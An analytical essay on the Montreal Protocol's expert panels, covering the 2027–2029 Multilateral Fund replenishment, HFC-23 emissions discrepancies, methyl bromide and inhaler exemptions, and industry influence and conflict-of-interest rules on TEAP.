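The task force accepted similar reasoning for HFC producers. China and India were already producing well below their limits, so it budgeted only for preparing their production plans. But consumption could grow from 100 units to perhaps 150 within a few years in a country where use of air conditioning is rising quickly, and it is cheaper to steer buyers towards other gases early than to replace equipment later. The Ozone Secretariat reported in October 2026 that HFC production and consumption in developing countries had been falling since 2023, which supports the donors' view, at least for the next few years.

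Recipients thought the estimate omitted some costs. Cuba argued that countries with low consumption have proportionally higher fixed costs, since even a small island state has to train technicians and license imports. The task force confirmed that, under its figures, these countries would have little left after fixed costs and training. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia wanted the total to cover digital tools, energy efficiency, atmospheric monitoring and the recovery of old refrigerants. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel also warned that the need could be about 15 per cent higher, because it had left out the cost of project management units and might have deducted too much for foreign ownership.

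Delegates spent the whole week of the July 2026 working group negotiating what to ask for next. Several opposed any calculation based on countries' latest consumption. In the list the Ozone Secretariat published in August, the task force was to use latest consumption for a low scenario and the baselines for a high one. Recipients also obtained high scenarios for small consumers and for refrigerant recovery. The low and high ends of the supplementary estimate were each only about 4 per cent below those of the first.

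### The $695 million settlement

The table sets the $695 million that the parties agreed in November beside some earlier rounds.

| Period | New contributions | Carried over, with interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | $455 million | $55 million | $510 million |
| 2003–2005 | $474 million | $99 million | $573 million |
| 2012–2014 | $400 million | $50 million | $450 million |
| 2018–2020 | $500 million | $40 million | $540 million |
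| 2021–2023 | $475 million | $65 million | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | $526 million | $439 million | $965 million |
| 2027–2029 | $360 million | $335 million | $695 million |

The total is the second largest in the Fund's history, but the new contributions are the smallest since the initial $240 million for 1991–1993, even before allowing for inflation. The Ozone Secretariat called the package "adequate". Many delegates said that it did not match real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

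The previous round had also been hard to settle. Delegates negotiated behind closed doors all week, and their compromise came into doubt in the final hours, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *MOP35 parties adopt 1bn multilateral fund replenishment to implement Montreal Protocol* (2023). In that round, the parties increased new contributions even though they had an unusually large sum left over from the pandemic years, when projects had stalled. Three years later, they used the leftover money to reduce new contributions by almost a third.

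The gap between $695 million and the estimate could mean that the estimate was too high or that the parties gave too little. Unspent money is some evidence that the estimate was too high. The $335 million carried over is about 35 per cent of the previous budget, and by October 2026 the Fund had approved only $174.5 million in total for first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries. But money can also go unspent while the need remains, because governments are slow to write plans and the Executive Committee is slow to approve them.

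If the Fund covers its standing costs and pays the May report's low figure for HCFCs, which developing countries must almost eliminate by 2030, it will have $115 million left for HFCs, about a sixth of the low estimate. Either the HFC estimate was far too high, as the donors' argument about baselines implies, or much of the work will move to later years. allAfrica reported that TEAP already expected a need of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030–2032.

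Countries' compliance with their 2029 and 2030 limits would be more informative than the Fund's spending over the next three years, which will not settle the question because the Fund can spend only the money it has. For countries that miss their limits, it would also be useful to know whether they had applied for help and been refused.

### HFC-23: two ways to count one gas

HFC-23 forms as an unwanted by-product when factories make HCFC-22. By the treaty's values, a kilogram of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy as much HFC-23 as practicable.

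A factory estimates its emissions by multiplying its HCFC-22 output by the rate at which HFC-23 forms, usually a few per cent, and subtracting what it captures or destroys. Atmospheric scientists start from the air instead:

$$E=\frac{dB}{dt}+\frac{B}{\tau}$$

Here *E* is the world's yearly emissions, *B* is the mass of HFC-23 in the atmosphere and *τ* is its lifetime, about 228 years. If the concentration rises by one part per trillion in a year, the atmosphere has gained about 12,400 tonnes. Factories must also have emitted roughly 2,000 tonnes to replace what broke down. So little breaks down each year that an error in the lifetime hardly affects the global total. The total is therefore hard to dispute, but it does not show which country the gas came from.

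In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues compared reported cuts in HFC-23 emissions with measurements of the air. Controls reported by China and India should have cut world emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, to about 2,400 tonnes a year. The measurements indicated emissions of 15,900 tonnes in 2018, more than in any earlier year. Stanley's team concluded that either the reported cuts had not fully happened or factories were making HCFC-22, which produces HFC-23 as a by-product, without reporting it.

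The discrepancy was one of the more contentious subjects at the November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The parties asked SAP and TEAP for a joint update, since SAP's scientists work with the air measurements and TEAP's experts know how the plants operate. They also asked countries that make HCFC-22 to explain how they calculate their emissions, and the Secretariat passed the replies to both panels.

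The panels presented their update in Kigali in November 2026, and the gap remained. The parties encouraged governments to share emissions estimates based on observations, but only voluntarily, and asked SAP for further analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, which would help locate the sources. India and Saudi Arabia had insisted in July that such stations must not become a means of enforcement, and possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data.

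Another SAP report may narrow the possible explanations, but it is unlikely to close the gap, because the missing information is mostly factory records and measurements near the factories, which the panels cannot compel anyone to provide. A request for more analysis also lets governments respond to an awkward finding without acting on it.

### The HFC studies before Kigali

Commissioned studies helped more in the years before the 2016 Kigali Amendment. Governments had been proposing controls on HFCs since 2009, but several large developing countries refused for years to negotiate on them formally. They did agree to ask TEAP about alternatives, and between 2012 and 2016 its task forces wrote a series of reports that reviewed the gases available for each use, examined how well they worked in very hot countries, and projected HFC demand with and without controls. One set of projections compared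 demand if manufacturers in developing countries began switching to alternatives in 2020 with demand if they waited until 2025.

Negotiators therefore had a common list of alternatives and a way to see how much a later start would harm the climate. The work on hot countries is clearly related to the outcome, because the parties agreed to a temporary exemption for certain air-conditioning equipment in countries with long periods above 35°C and told TEAP to keep reviewing whether those countries still needed it. The studies gave governments that were not ready to negotiate a reason to keep discussing the details, but did not produce the political agreement.

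### Workload and loaded questions

Six of the 19 people on the 2026 replenishment task force also co-chaired TEAP's standing committees, and all five committees were represented. While serving on the task force, the six were also preparing the yearly progress report and the full assessment due in December. TEAP and its committees rely on more than 150 volunteers. The Secretariat normally pays travel costs only for those from developing countries, so the others need support from an employer or a government.

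Delegations can add questions with little effort, so they can easily overload the experts. In July 2026 one group of delegates wanted the task force to explore technologies for monitoring the Protocol. Others, including the Secretariat, objected that the request was too broad for an already overstretched team, and its supporters withdrew it. Delegates kept most of the other proposed additions in some form.

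Some of the questions were also poorly suited to technical experts. The parties asked the task force to allow for how quickly the remaining countries would ratify the Kigali Amendment, which is a political forecast. They asked it to price a possible fund for refrigerant recovery that the Executive Committee would not consider until June 2027. Under the terms of reference, it also had to take account of digital tools in repair work, but TEAP had no method for including them in the estimate, so it described them in a separate chapter and left them out of the total.

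Delegates can also disagree about how a task force's report should be used. Cuba wanted the Executive Committee to use the task force's chapter on small consumers when it revised its funding rules. The European Union, Canada and the United States replied that the report was not meant for that. One argument in the official record was that the working group could ask the task force for more analysis but had no mandate to make requests of the Executive Committee. Cuba's proposal lapsed.

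A task force can only partly counter a question designed to favour one side. It cannot replace the parties' method with its own, but it can show how much each assumption changes the result, as the 2026 team did with its two payment schedules. It can also leave a political choice to the parties. The team considered costing HCFC work at the latest rates approved for China, the largest consumer, but said it would need the parties' guidance first. Using those rates could have changed the range considerably.

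## Judging exemption requests: inhalers and methyl bromide

After a phase-out date, a government that still wants to produce or import a banned substance needs the parties' permission. TEAP's committees review each request, called a *nomination*, and recommend how much to allow. This affects particular companies and growers more directly than any other part of the committees' work.

### Two tests

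For CFCs and most other substances, the parties use the *essential-use* test, which they adopted in 1992 as decision IV/25. A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no feasible and acceptable alternative exists. Users must also have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing stocks must be too small to meet the need.

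Methyl bromide has a test of its own. Growers inject this toxic fumigant into soil before planting to kill insects, worms and fungi. Manufacturers made about 76,000 tonnes for agriculture in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would phase it out by 2005, and they adopted a *critical-use* test, decision IX/6, for what remained. TEAP's *Critical Use Nominations* (2003) gives the conditions:

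- Going without the gas would cause "a significant market disruption".
- The user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and the circumstances.
- Users have taken all feasible steps to minimise use and emissions.
- Existing stocks cannot meet the need.
- The country is making an appropriate effort to develop and approve alternatives.

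A strawberry grower therefore does not have to show that society needs strawberries. The nominating government itself decides whether the market would be disrupted, because the parties asked TEAP to review only the other conditions.

### From nomination to decision

Governments that wanted methyl bromide for 2005 had to send their nominations to the Secretariat by early 2003. The methyl bromide committee could recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing. After TEAP reviewed the committee's findings, governments could offer more information at the July working group, and the Meeting of the Parties could grant more or less than TEAP recommended. Essential-use nominations go through much the same process.

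### CFC inhalers

Most asthma inhalers once used CFCs to propel the medicine into the lungs. When developed countries ended other uses of CFCs in 1996, companies were only beginning to sell inhalers with HFC propellants, and each new product needed clinical trials and approval from medicines regulators. The parties therefore granted exemptions and reviewed them every year.

They were able to withdraw the exemptions gradually, starting with medicines that had good substitutes. Before the transition, 60 per cent of CFC inhalers contained salbutamol, a drug that relieves asthma attacks. UNEP told delegates in 2003 that suitable alternatives were available worldwide and that some countries had already declared CFC salbutamol inhalers non-essential. TEAP suggested that governments state how much of their request was for salbutamol. That November the parties required developed countries that wanted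 more exemptions to submit plans for ending their use of CFC salbutamol inhalers.

| Year | CFCs authorised for US inhalers (tonnes) | CFCs authorised for Chinese inhalers (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,000 | – |
| 2008 | 385 | – |
| 2009 | 282 | – |
| 2010 | 92 | About 970 |
| 2011 | None | About 740 |
| 2013 | None | About 390 |
| 2015 | None | About 180 |

China needed no exemption before 2010 because developing countries still had a general CFC allowance. Its last exemption for inhalers was for 2015, and no country has received one since.

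These figures show that yearly review can keep up as substitutes become available, but not that the review led to the substitutes. Drug companies had a commercial reason to switch because they had new, patented inhalers to sell. The switch also left American patients without cheap generic salbutamol inhalers for several years. The HFC propellants are now being phased out too. In 2026 TEAP reported that a company had launched in Britain the first inhaler with a propellant that warms the climate less.

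### The first methyl bromide requests

In 2003 governments submitted 63 nominations for methyl bromide, which the committee divided into 107 separate uses. Many lacked basic information, such as which pest the growers needed to kill or how well they had tested the alternatives. In some, governments stated that growers used the gas on only a small part of a crop but didn't explain what protected the rest. After the committee sent them questions, governments withdrew 13 of the requests.

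Some committee members argued that they could not recommend a request on technical grounds without technical data, while others thought that finding the data was the committee's own job. The co-chairs decided that in this first year the committee would generally accept a government's statements unless it had specific scientific evidence against them. Members who disagreed warned that this would damage the committee's credibility, and TEAP reported the split without naming anyone.

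As a compromise, the committee created a category called "noted" for claims it could not verify. Australia, for example, wanted 25 tonnes for cut flowers grown in open fields. The committee knew of several suitable alternatives and could not tell why growers were unable to use them, but it accepted Australia's word and noted the request. It fully recommended another 7 tonnes for flowers and bulbs because Australia explained that those growers planted on steep slopes where the alternatives did not work.

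The economic part of the test was even weaker. The parties had never defined "economic feasibility", so when a government said that an alternative cost too much, the committee accepted this without comment in its final review. It also set aside the requirement to develop alternatives, because the nominations varied too much in quality. Some countries had begun their research only two or three years earlier, although the parties had controlled methyl bromide since 1992.

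The committee reduced some requests. It calculated that 30 grams of methyl bromide per square metre was enough for most soils, and that growers could use less if they covered the ground with a film that kept the gas in.

Several members had helped prepare the nominations the committee was judging, which TEAP attributed to the small number of experts on methyl bromide. Members had to disclose their involvement, and stricter rules on disclosure and recusal came later. The sociologist Brian Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, adds that methyl bromide producers had sat on the committee from the start. Unlike CFC producers, these companies had no substitutes to sell when they joined the ozone committees.

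In November 2003 the parties told TEAP to replace the "noted" category, which had covered 47 nominations for 10,514 tonnes, with a clear recommendation for or against each request. By March 2004 the committee had recommended 44 of the 47 in whole or in part, for 8,511 tonnes, according to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004). It still gave governments the benefit of the doubt when it could not check a claim.

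### The special meeting of March 2004

The parties had failed to agree on exemptions in November, so they held the first extraordinary meeting in the Protocol's history, in Montreal. The United States wanted exemptions for three years at once, beginning with 9,446 tonnes for 2005, about 37 per cent of its 1991 baseline. Developed countries had been required to cut their use to 30 per cent of the baseline in 2003, so American use could have risen after the official phase-out. The European Community wanted yearly decisions and steadily smaller amounts.

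The pressure to settle was considerable. *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance* (Gareau, 2017) records that an American delegate had warned at the November meeting that refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition" at home that supported international agreements. Gareau describes this as a threat to leave the Protocol. The quoted words contain no such threat, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) mentions rumours that the United States might withdraw.

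At the meeting, California's strawberry growers asked for more than the committee had recommended. Jonathan Banks, the committee's co-chair, immediately told delegates that he agreed with the growers' new figure of 1,542 tonnes. A European delegate objected that he was making recommendations "as though it were some kind of auction system". Banks then said that he had not meant to endorse the figure, and the parties sent the request back to the committee for proper review.

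In the 2003 round, governments initially requested 15,838 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, and the committee recommended 13,158. The parties granted 13,256 tonnes, including an increase for Spain. The United States received 8,942 tonnes, about two-thirds of the total. The exemptions were for one year only, and the parties capped new production at 30 per cent of the baseline. American users therefore had to take at least 1,283 tonnes from stocks.

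The committee had also announced that it would change its standard for judging nominations. The United States and eight other countries objected that only the parties could do this. They had a good legal argument, since the committee works under the parties' instructions, but their objection kept a lenient standard in place while a new working group reviewed the committee's procedures.

### The decline in American exemptions

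In November 2004 the parties granted the United States another 611 tonnes for 2005, bringing its total to 9,553 tonnes, slightly more than it had sought in March. The table shows its later exemptions alongside the stocks reported in EPA's *Methyl Bromide*.

| Year | US exemption (tonnes) | Share of 1991 baseline | US stocks at start of year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% | 12,994 |
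| 2006 | 8,082 | 32% | 9,974 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% | 7,941 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% | 6,458 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 17% | 4,271 |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13% | 3,064 |
| 2013 | 562 | 2% | 627 |
| 2015 | 377 | 1% | 158 |

From 2005 to 2009, the country began each year with more methyl bromide in stock than its entire exemption. Decision IX/6 allows new production only if stocks are insufficient, so the parties appear to have applied that condition very loosely. Some of the stock may have been unavailable to the growers who needed it, but unavailability on that scale would need explaining.

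The parties did not always follow the committee. For 2006 it recommended 6,898 tonnes for the United States and rejected 2,183, according to TEAP's *Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2004), but after a second special meeting in 2005 the parties had authorised 8,082 tonnes. By 2010 they were granting less than the United States requested. The request for that year was 15.7 per cent of the baseline, according to *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, and the parties allowed 13 per cent.

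The last American exemptions for methyl bromide, in 2016, went only to California strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured pork. Other countries continued to request small amounts until 2025.

### Did the process protect growers?

Gareau made his fullest criticism in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013). As Deborah Scott's *Book Review* (2014) explains, he argues that the treaty moved from protecting society to protecting profits. Companies could keep using CFCs only where society needed them, while growers could keep using methyl bromide if losing it would hurt their market. He thinks the United States used the exemptions to protect its strawberry and tomato growers from foreign competitors, particularly in China, where strawberry growers used very little methyl bromide.

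The wording of the two tests strongly supports him on the legal change. American strawberries would almost certainly have failed the essential-use test. There is also good evidence that many growers could have managed without the gas. According to a UNEP meeting paper, by 2003 projects paid for by the Multilateral Fund had found effective alternatives for every crop they tested except ginseng in China and fresh dates in North Africa. One project in Argentina trained about 3,000 farmers in its first year.

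That evidence is less conclusive for a particular field in California, because pests and soils differ and state or local rules restricted some of the alternative fumigants. The committee accepted such rules as grounds for an exemption if growers had no other option. An American grower could therefore lack a usable alternative even though a farmer elsewhere had found one.

Gareau has a weaker case that producers' influence on the committee explains the exemptions. The committee rejected almost a quarter of the American request for 2006, and governments raised the amount. Governments had also written the market test and kept the power to judge market disruption themselves. Members' ties to growers may have made the committee more lenient, but even a committee without such ties would have struggled to refuse many requests given the same evidence and instructions.

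Defenders of the process can point out that American exemptions fell every year and then ended. Gareau predicted in 2010 that future phase-outs without clear economic gains would be "sluggish at best", and the methyl bromide phase-out was slow. But the exemptions would probably have lasted longer if their only purpose had been to protect growers. Yearly decisions let the parties reduce them as alternatives improved, which would have been harder with the three-year exemptions that the United States wanted.

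The decline is weaker evidence of the effect of the committee's review, because other countries went through the same review and gave up methyl bromide much sooner. By 2009 the United States had more than 90 per cent of the world's exemptions, Gareau reports. The difference probably had more to do with national politics and regulation than with the committee. NRDC, an American environmental group that had opposed the large requests, praised the rapid cuts in Europe and Australia in *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer* and called the United States "the one big exception".

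The delay also did harm that the eventual phase-out does not undo. From 2005 to 2016, the parties authorised about 42,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for the United States, more than one and a half times its annual baseline use. At the treaty's ozone depletion potential of 0.6, that is equivalent to about 25,000 tonnes of CFC-11. This is far less than the unexpected CFC-11 emissions of the 2010s, but the parties had not authorised those emissions.

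### Quarantine and pre-shipment use

Users of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment need no exemption. Quarantine treatment kills pests that an importing country wants to keep out, and pre-shipment treatment removes other pests from goods before export. Governments report how much they use but do not have to show that they lack alternatives.

TEAP reported in May 2026 that production for these purposes had risen from 8,026 tonnes in 2023 to 8,935 in 2024. The United States and India account for almost half of reported consumption. TEAP estimates that 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year escape into the air. Studies of Chinese emissions found 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year that nobody has explained, so there may be other sources.

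The exemption also depends on how a government labels a use. The United States is the only party that counts soil fumigation for nursery plants as quarantine. Other countries treated it as a controlled use and phased it out through the critical-use process. In 2009 American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes this way, about a third of the country's critical-use exemption that year. Their use seems to have fallen since, but the committee has no accurate current figure.

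New Zealand cut its use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024 without a treaty limit requiring it to. It did this partly by treating logs in ships' holds with phosphine, another fumigant. Stricter safety rules also made methyl bromide more expensive to use by requiring fumigators to capture the gas afterwards. At the port of Tauranga they captured 98 per cent of it. But some of the reduction is misleading, because exporters arranged for logs to be fumigated on arrival in India instead.

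Some countries may need methyl bromide against particular quarantine pests for a long time. The case for pre-shipment use is much weaker, since TEAP found several alternatives that work at least as well and are safer for people and the goods. It suggested that the parties consider limiting the exemption to quarantine. Many governments still confuse the two categories, so they would first have to work out how much of their use belongs in each.

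## Industry experts on the technology panel

All five of TEAP's committees, including the methyl bromide committee, have members whose employers could gain or lose money from what the parties decide.

### Why the panel needed company staff

Before governments ban a gas, they need to know whether industry can manage without it, and the people best able to tell them usually work for the companies concerned. A chemical producer knows how a gas behaves and what it costs to make, but a refrigerator manufacturer knows whether its compressors will last as long on a different gas and how much changing the production line would cost. The companies that use a chemical therefore have most of the relevant knowledge, and they also bear the cost if a substitute fails.

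Outsiders can ask these companies about substitutes, as Rand and the US National Academy of Sciences did about a decade before the panel's first report. But companies that opposed controls had little reason to point out easy ways of complying. On a committee, an engineer who says that a substitute cannot work may be contradicted by another who already uses it.

TEAP sometimes needs people with very specific knowledge. In 2026 it was looking for people who overhaul aircraft, make polystyrene foam in India and China, or recover halon from ships broken up in Pakistan. Retirements had also left the foams committee short of people who know how manufacturers produce foam-blowing gases.

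Even members from industry cannot always share what companies know. In July 2026 delegates asked what kinds of fire suppression protect data centres. Adam Chattaway, a co-chair of the fire suppression committee, could give only an overview because the details were proprietary to the suppression companies, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026).

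### Who employs the members

TEAP's May 2026 report lists an affiliation for every member. The table counts each of the 139 members once and leaves out five people who serve only as consulting experts. TEAP says it has more than 150 experts, perhaps because it counts the 156 seats on the list rather than people.

In the table, *producers* are companies that mainly make or sell the gases, including substitutes and recycled gas. *Users* are companies that mainly use the gases or sell related equipment, materials or treatments. A company that does both, such as Daikin, which makes air conditioners and refrigerants, is listed under its main business. Government laboratories count as government.

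| Employer | Foams | Fire suppression | Methyl bromide | Medical and chemicals | Refrigeration | TEAP only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Users | 13 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 41 |
| Industry associations and schemes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Independent experts and consultancies | 3 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 38 |
| Government | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
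| Universities and hospitals | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 22 |
| Other research bodies and non-profits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 20 | 15 | 39 | 42 | 4 | 139 |

Companies employ 52 of the 139 members, a little over a third, and users outnumber producers by almost four to one. Company staff form a majority on the foams and fire suppression committees but hold only two of the 15 seats on the methyl bromide committee. On TEAP itself, which reviews the committees' reports, three of the 21 members work for companies.

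The count probably understates industry's presence. Some of the 28 people listed as independent had long careers in companies. John Owens used to work for 3M, which developed a replacement for halon, and Nick Campbell used to work for the chemical producer Arkema. Another ten members work for consultancies, which may have companies as clients. A few classifications are also debatable. For example, Jianjun Zhang, a co-chair of the Medical and Chemicals committee, comes from the Zhejiang Chemical Industry Research Institute, which the table classifies as a research body.

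### What members and their employers gained

Members receive no pay, and TEAP members can spend up to half their working time on the panel. According to Parson, companies agreed to this because their engineers came back with useful knowledge of what others had tried. Only people who understood the technology could bring back such knowledge, so companies had a reason to send good engineers instead of lobbyists.

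Stephen Andersen co-chaired the panel while working for the US Environmental Protection Agency. He and Madhava Sarma, a former head of the Ozone Secretariat, wrote an insider's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer: The United Nations History* (2002). Andersen gives much of the credit to companies that promised early to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals and then helped others do the same. He knew the people from these companies well, but he had also recruited many of them to the panel, so his praise of the panel was partly a judgment of his own work.

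In *Ozone Connections* (2002), the sociologists Penelope Canan and Nancy Reichman studied the relationships among the panel's experts. They interviewed and surveyed people involved in the panel's work, observed them at meetings, and used network analysis, which maps who knows and works with whom. They concluded that the panel depended on trust between members and on members' connections in their own companies and governments. A member who was convinced that a substitute worked could persuade colleagues at home to try it when a written report might not have.

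Their method is well suited to explaining how the group held together, but less suited to showing that these relationships sped up the phase-outs. The same people also faced legal deadlines, and there was no similar treaty without such a network to compare against. Close relationships can also make people reluctant to challenge a colleague.

The parties' code of conduct, in UNEP's decision XXIV/8, is in some tension with these rewards. It forbids members to knowingly benefit from information they obtain through their duties if it is not generally available to the public, and an engineer may learn a good deal of such information during a week with competitors.

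TEAP reported in 2026 that some companies now refuse to pay for their staff to travel to meetings or to give them time off to attend. If this continues, the companies with the most at stake are the most likely to keep sending people, which could make the membership less balanced even if the rules stay the same.

### The conflict-of-interest rules

The parties adopted the current rules in 2012, in decision XXIV/8. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a company, government or campaign group. Each year they must disclose their potential conflicts of interest and who pays for their participation, and they must report any material change within 30 days. The interests to disclose include jobs, consultancies, shares, patents and research grants, and some of these rules extend to a member's partner and dependants. TEAP's disclosures are on the Ozone Secretariat's website.

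A member may withhold information for reasons such as commercial confidentiality or national security, but must then say so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. This rule is particularly important for consultants who cannot name their clients.

The rules define a conflict as a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity, or appears to. An interest that gives someone an unfair advantage also counts, but a strong opinion does not. If strong opinions counted, members could try to exclude an engineer simply for having long argued that a particular refrigerant was too dangerous. The parties expected members to have different views and affiliations, and asked for a balance between them "so far as possible".

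If members cannot settle a possible conflict by discussion, they can consult an advisory body made up of the working group's co-chairs and the president of the Meeting of the Parties' bureau, or use an outside mediator. As a last resort, a committee's co-chairs can exclude an ordinary member from a topic. The member can appeal to TEAP, where exclusion needs a three-quarters majority.

Excluding a member of TEAP itself from a discussion also takes three-quarters of the other members. With the present 21 members, that means 15 of the other 20, so six can block it. Dismissing a member from the panel takes fewer votes, because the rules require only a two-thirds majority, or 14 of 21.

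### What the rules leave out

The rules do not cover interests that might arise later. A member who has applied for a job with a refrigerant producer has a current interest, but one who only hopes to work there has nothing to disclose. Under the code, former members are not to take improper advantage of their old position, but there is no waiting period before they can work for a company that their advice affected. The rules also exclude past interests that cannot reasonably affect the work. Someone who retired from a producer last year may therefore have no conflict under the rules, even after decades of loyalty to its products.

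Outsiders also have difficulty seeing whether the rules work. Observers may not attend meetings, only members and people they designate can see drafts, and the advisory body's advice on individual cases is confidential. Engineers can more easily admit problems with their own company's product in a closed meeting, but closed meetings also hide any pressure from colleagues. Members of the public can send comments on a report to the committee's co-chairs, who must reply, and anyone can offer the committees information.

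Some companies have also provided places to meet. According to the Ozone Secretariat, industry hosted three of the 12 committee meetings in 2024 and 2025:

- The foams committee met in April 2024 at ISOPA, a European trade association for producers of the main ingredients of polyurethane foam.
- The refrigeration committee met in April 2025 at Danfoss, a Danish maker of refrigeration components.
- Midea, a Chinese air-conditioner manufacturer, hosted the refrigeration committee that October.

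The code bars members from accepting significant hospitality from organisations that have dealings with the panel, but allows "customary hospitality". The Secretariat says the committees look for cheap venues, and the panel told delegates that committees sometimes combine meetings with field visits. A free meeting room is weak evidence that anyone influenced a report. Danfoss's employee on the refrigeration committee has far more opportunity to influence that committee's report than a meeting host does.

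But avoiding the appearance of favour would cost little. The parties' trust fund paid meeting costs of $7,620 when the refrigeration committee met in Luxor in 2022 and $5,322 when it met in Paris in 2023.

### Has industry captured the panel?

Regulatory capture means that an industry controls a body that is supposed to serve the public. TEAP is an obvious candidate for capture because a phase-out creates a market for companies that sell substitutes. Chemours and Solstice, for example, make newer refrigerants and have employees on the committees. The methyl bromide committee's only consulting expert works for Draslovka, which sells ethane dinitrile. The committee lists that gas among the alternatives that work at least as well as methyl bromide for pre-shipment treatment.

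These connections are not enough to prove capture, because a company can benefit from correct advice. The methyl bromide committee also recommends heat, cold and irradiation, which compete with Draslovka's product. In 1989 the technology panel expected HCFCs and HFCs to take at most about 40 per cent of the CFC market, a forecast that chemical producers would have been unlikely to choose if they had controlled the panel.

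The fire suppression committee, where users are well represented, has also opposed requests from users. According to TEAP, the committee evaluated the first two requests for new halon production after the phase-out, and the parties rejected both on its recommendation. No country has asked again. However, the rejections helped part of the industry, because companies that sell recycled halon benefit when nobody makes more.

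In 2026 the Medical and Chemicals committee was similarly careful with a patented method for destroying unwanted gases, submitted by Canada. The submission said the developers had tested the method on more than 60 compounds, but it included usable data for only four. The committee recommended approving the method for the three groups of chemicals to which those four belong, and declined to judge it for the rest.

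### The 2026 dispute over neutrality

The argument over PFAS, a large group of persistent fluorinated chemicals, is more troubling. In July 2026 TEAP told delegates that the phrase "forever chemicals" wrongly implied long-term harm. It said many people mistakenly believed that all PFAS are toxic and build up in living things, as is true of two notorious members of the group. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), TEAP then advocated aligning jurisdictions' rules more closely, taking account of the characteristics of individual PFAS.

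The European Union, which was preparing broad PFAS restrictions, questioned the panel about this. Ashley Woodcock, a co-chair of TEAP, replied that its advice was always "policy-neutral" and that it did not intend to interfere in any party's regulatory process. Woodcock added that regulations, and delays in deciding on them, affected which substitutes were available, according to the Ozone Secretariat's addendum to the *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). TEAP also said that it was not targeting any one country.

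The panel was entitled to discuss PFAS policies because the parties had asked it to assess how they might affect the choice of substitutes. TEAP reported that refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps account for about 90 per cent of the HFC supply that the Kigali Amendment limits. Broad PFAS rules could cover nearly all the HFCs and newer fluorinated refrigerants in common use, with HFC-32 the main exception. TEAP warned that countries might then switch more slowly to gases that warm the climate less, and might install fewer heat pumps.

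Calling for more closely aligned rules is harder to defend, because TEAP's terms of reference say that it does not recommend policy or judge the merit of national regulations. If the Bulletin's summary is accurate, TEAP went beyond describing the effects of regulation and said what kind it preferred.

TEAP's comments on harm were also more contentious than the word "mistakenly" suggests. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee concluded in March 2026 that grouping PFAS together, including fluorinated gases, was scientifically justified. It considered all of them hazardous because they are so persistent, according to the environmental federation EEB in *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS "forever chemicals"* (2026). TEAP may be right that many PFAS are much less toxic than the worst ones, but that does not answer the objection that a persistent chemical is hard to remove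 if it later proves harmful.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as PFAS. The *Scientists' Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs* (2025) defends a definition based on chemical structure, under which many refrigerants are PFAS. It says that fluorinated polymers, a family of durable plastics, are PFAS regardless of the evidence about their toxicity. A government could accept this definition and still regulate refrigerants differently from other PFAS, so the definition does not settle whether TEAP's policy preference was sensible.

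The European Union also corrected the panel's report for describing as "potential" a European ban on fluorinated foam-blowing gases from 2033, with an exception for safety. According to the Secretariat's draft report, the ban was already law. The panel itself admitted wrongly reporting that an American programme had approved a fluorinated replacement for halon in aircraft. Both errors made the future of fluorinated gases look more secure than it was, but two errors in a report of more than 130 pages are weak evidence of bias.

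People from outside industry also argued the panel's case. Woodcock, who presented its findings on PFAS, works for a hospital trust in Manchester. He may still have relied on colleagues from industry, but this is impossible to check because the panel's meetings are closed.

### When rival companies check one another

Competing interests on a committee can keep its report balanced, as in the case of inhalers. Two propellants are candidates to replace HFC-134a. Koura sells HFC-152a, which Chiesi and GSK have chosen for new inhalers, and Solstice sells HFO-1234ze(E), which AstraZeneca has chosen. Each of these five companies has an employee on the Medical and Chemicals committee.

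TEAP's report gives the main drawback of each gas. An inhaler with HFC-152a still has about a tenth of the carbon footprint of one with HFC-134a. HFO-1234ze(E) has almost no direct warming effect but could fall under some PFAS bans. If either side had tried to omit its own product's weakness, the other would have known enough to object and had a motive to do so. The committee also includes doctors, and its report notes that propellant-free inhalers suit many patients.

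For companies to check one another's claims, they have to expect controls. Before the Montreal Protocol, most companies that made or used CFCs were better off if governments did nothing. Once the treaty was in place, a company that had already found a substitute gained if its competitors had to switch too, and it could contradict those who said switching was impossible. Methyl bromide producers joined their committee without a substitute to sell, so they had no such reason to support a phase-out.

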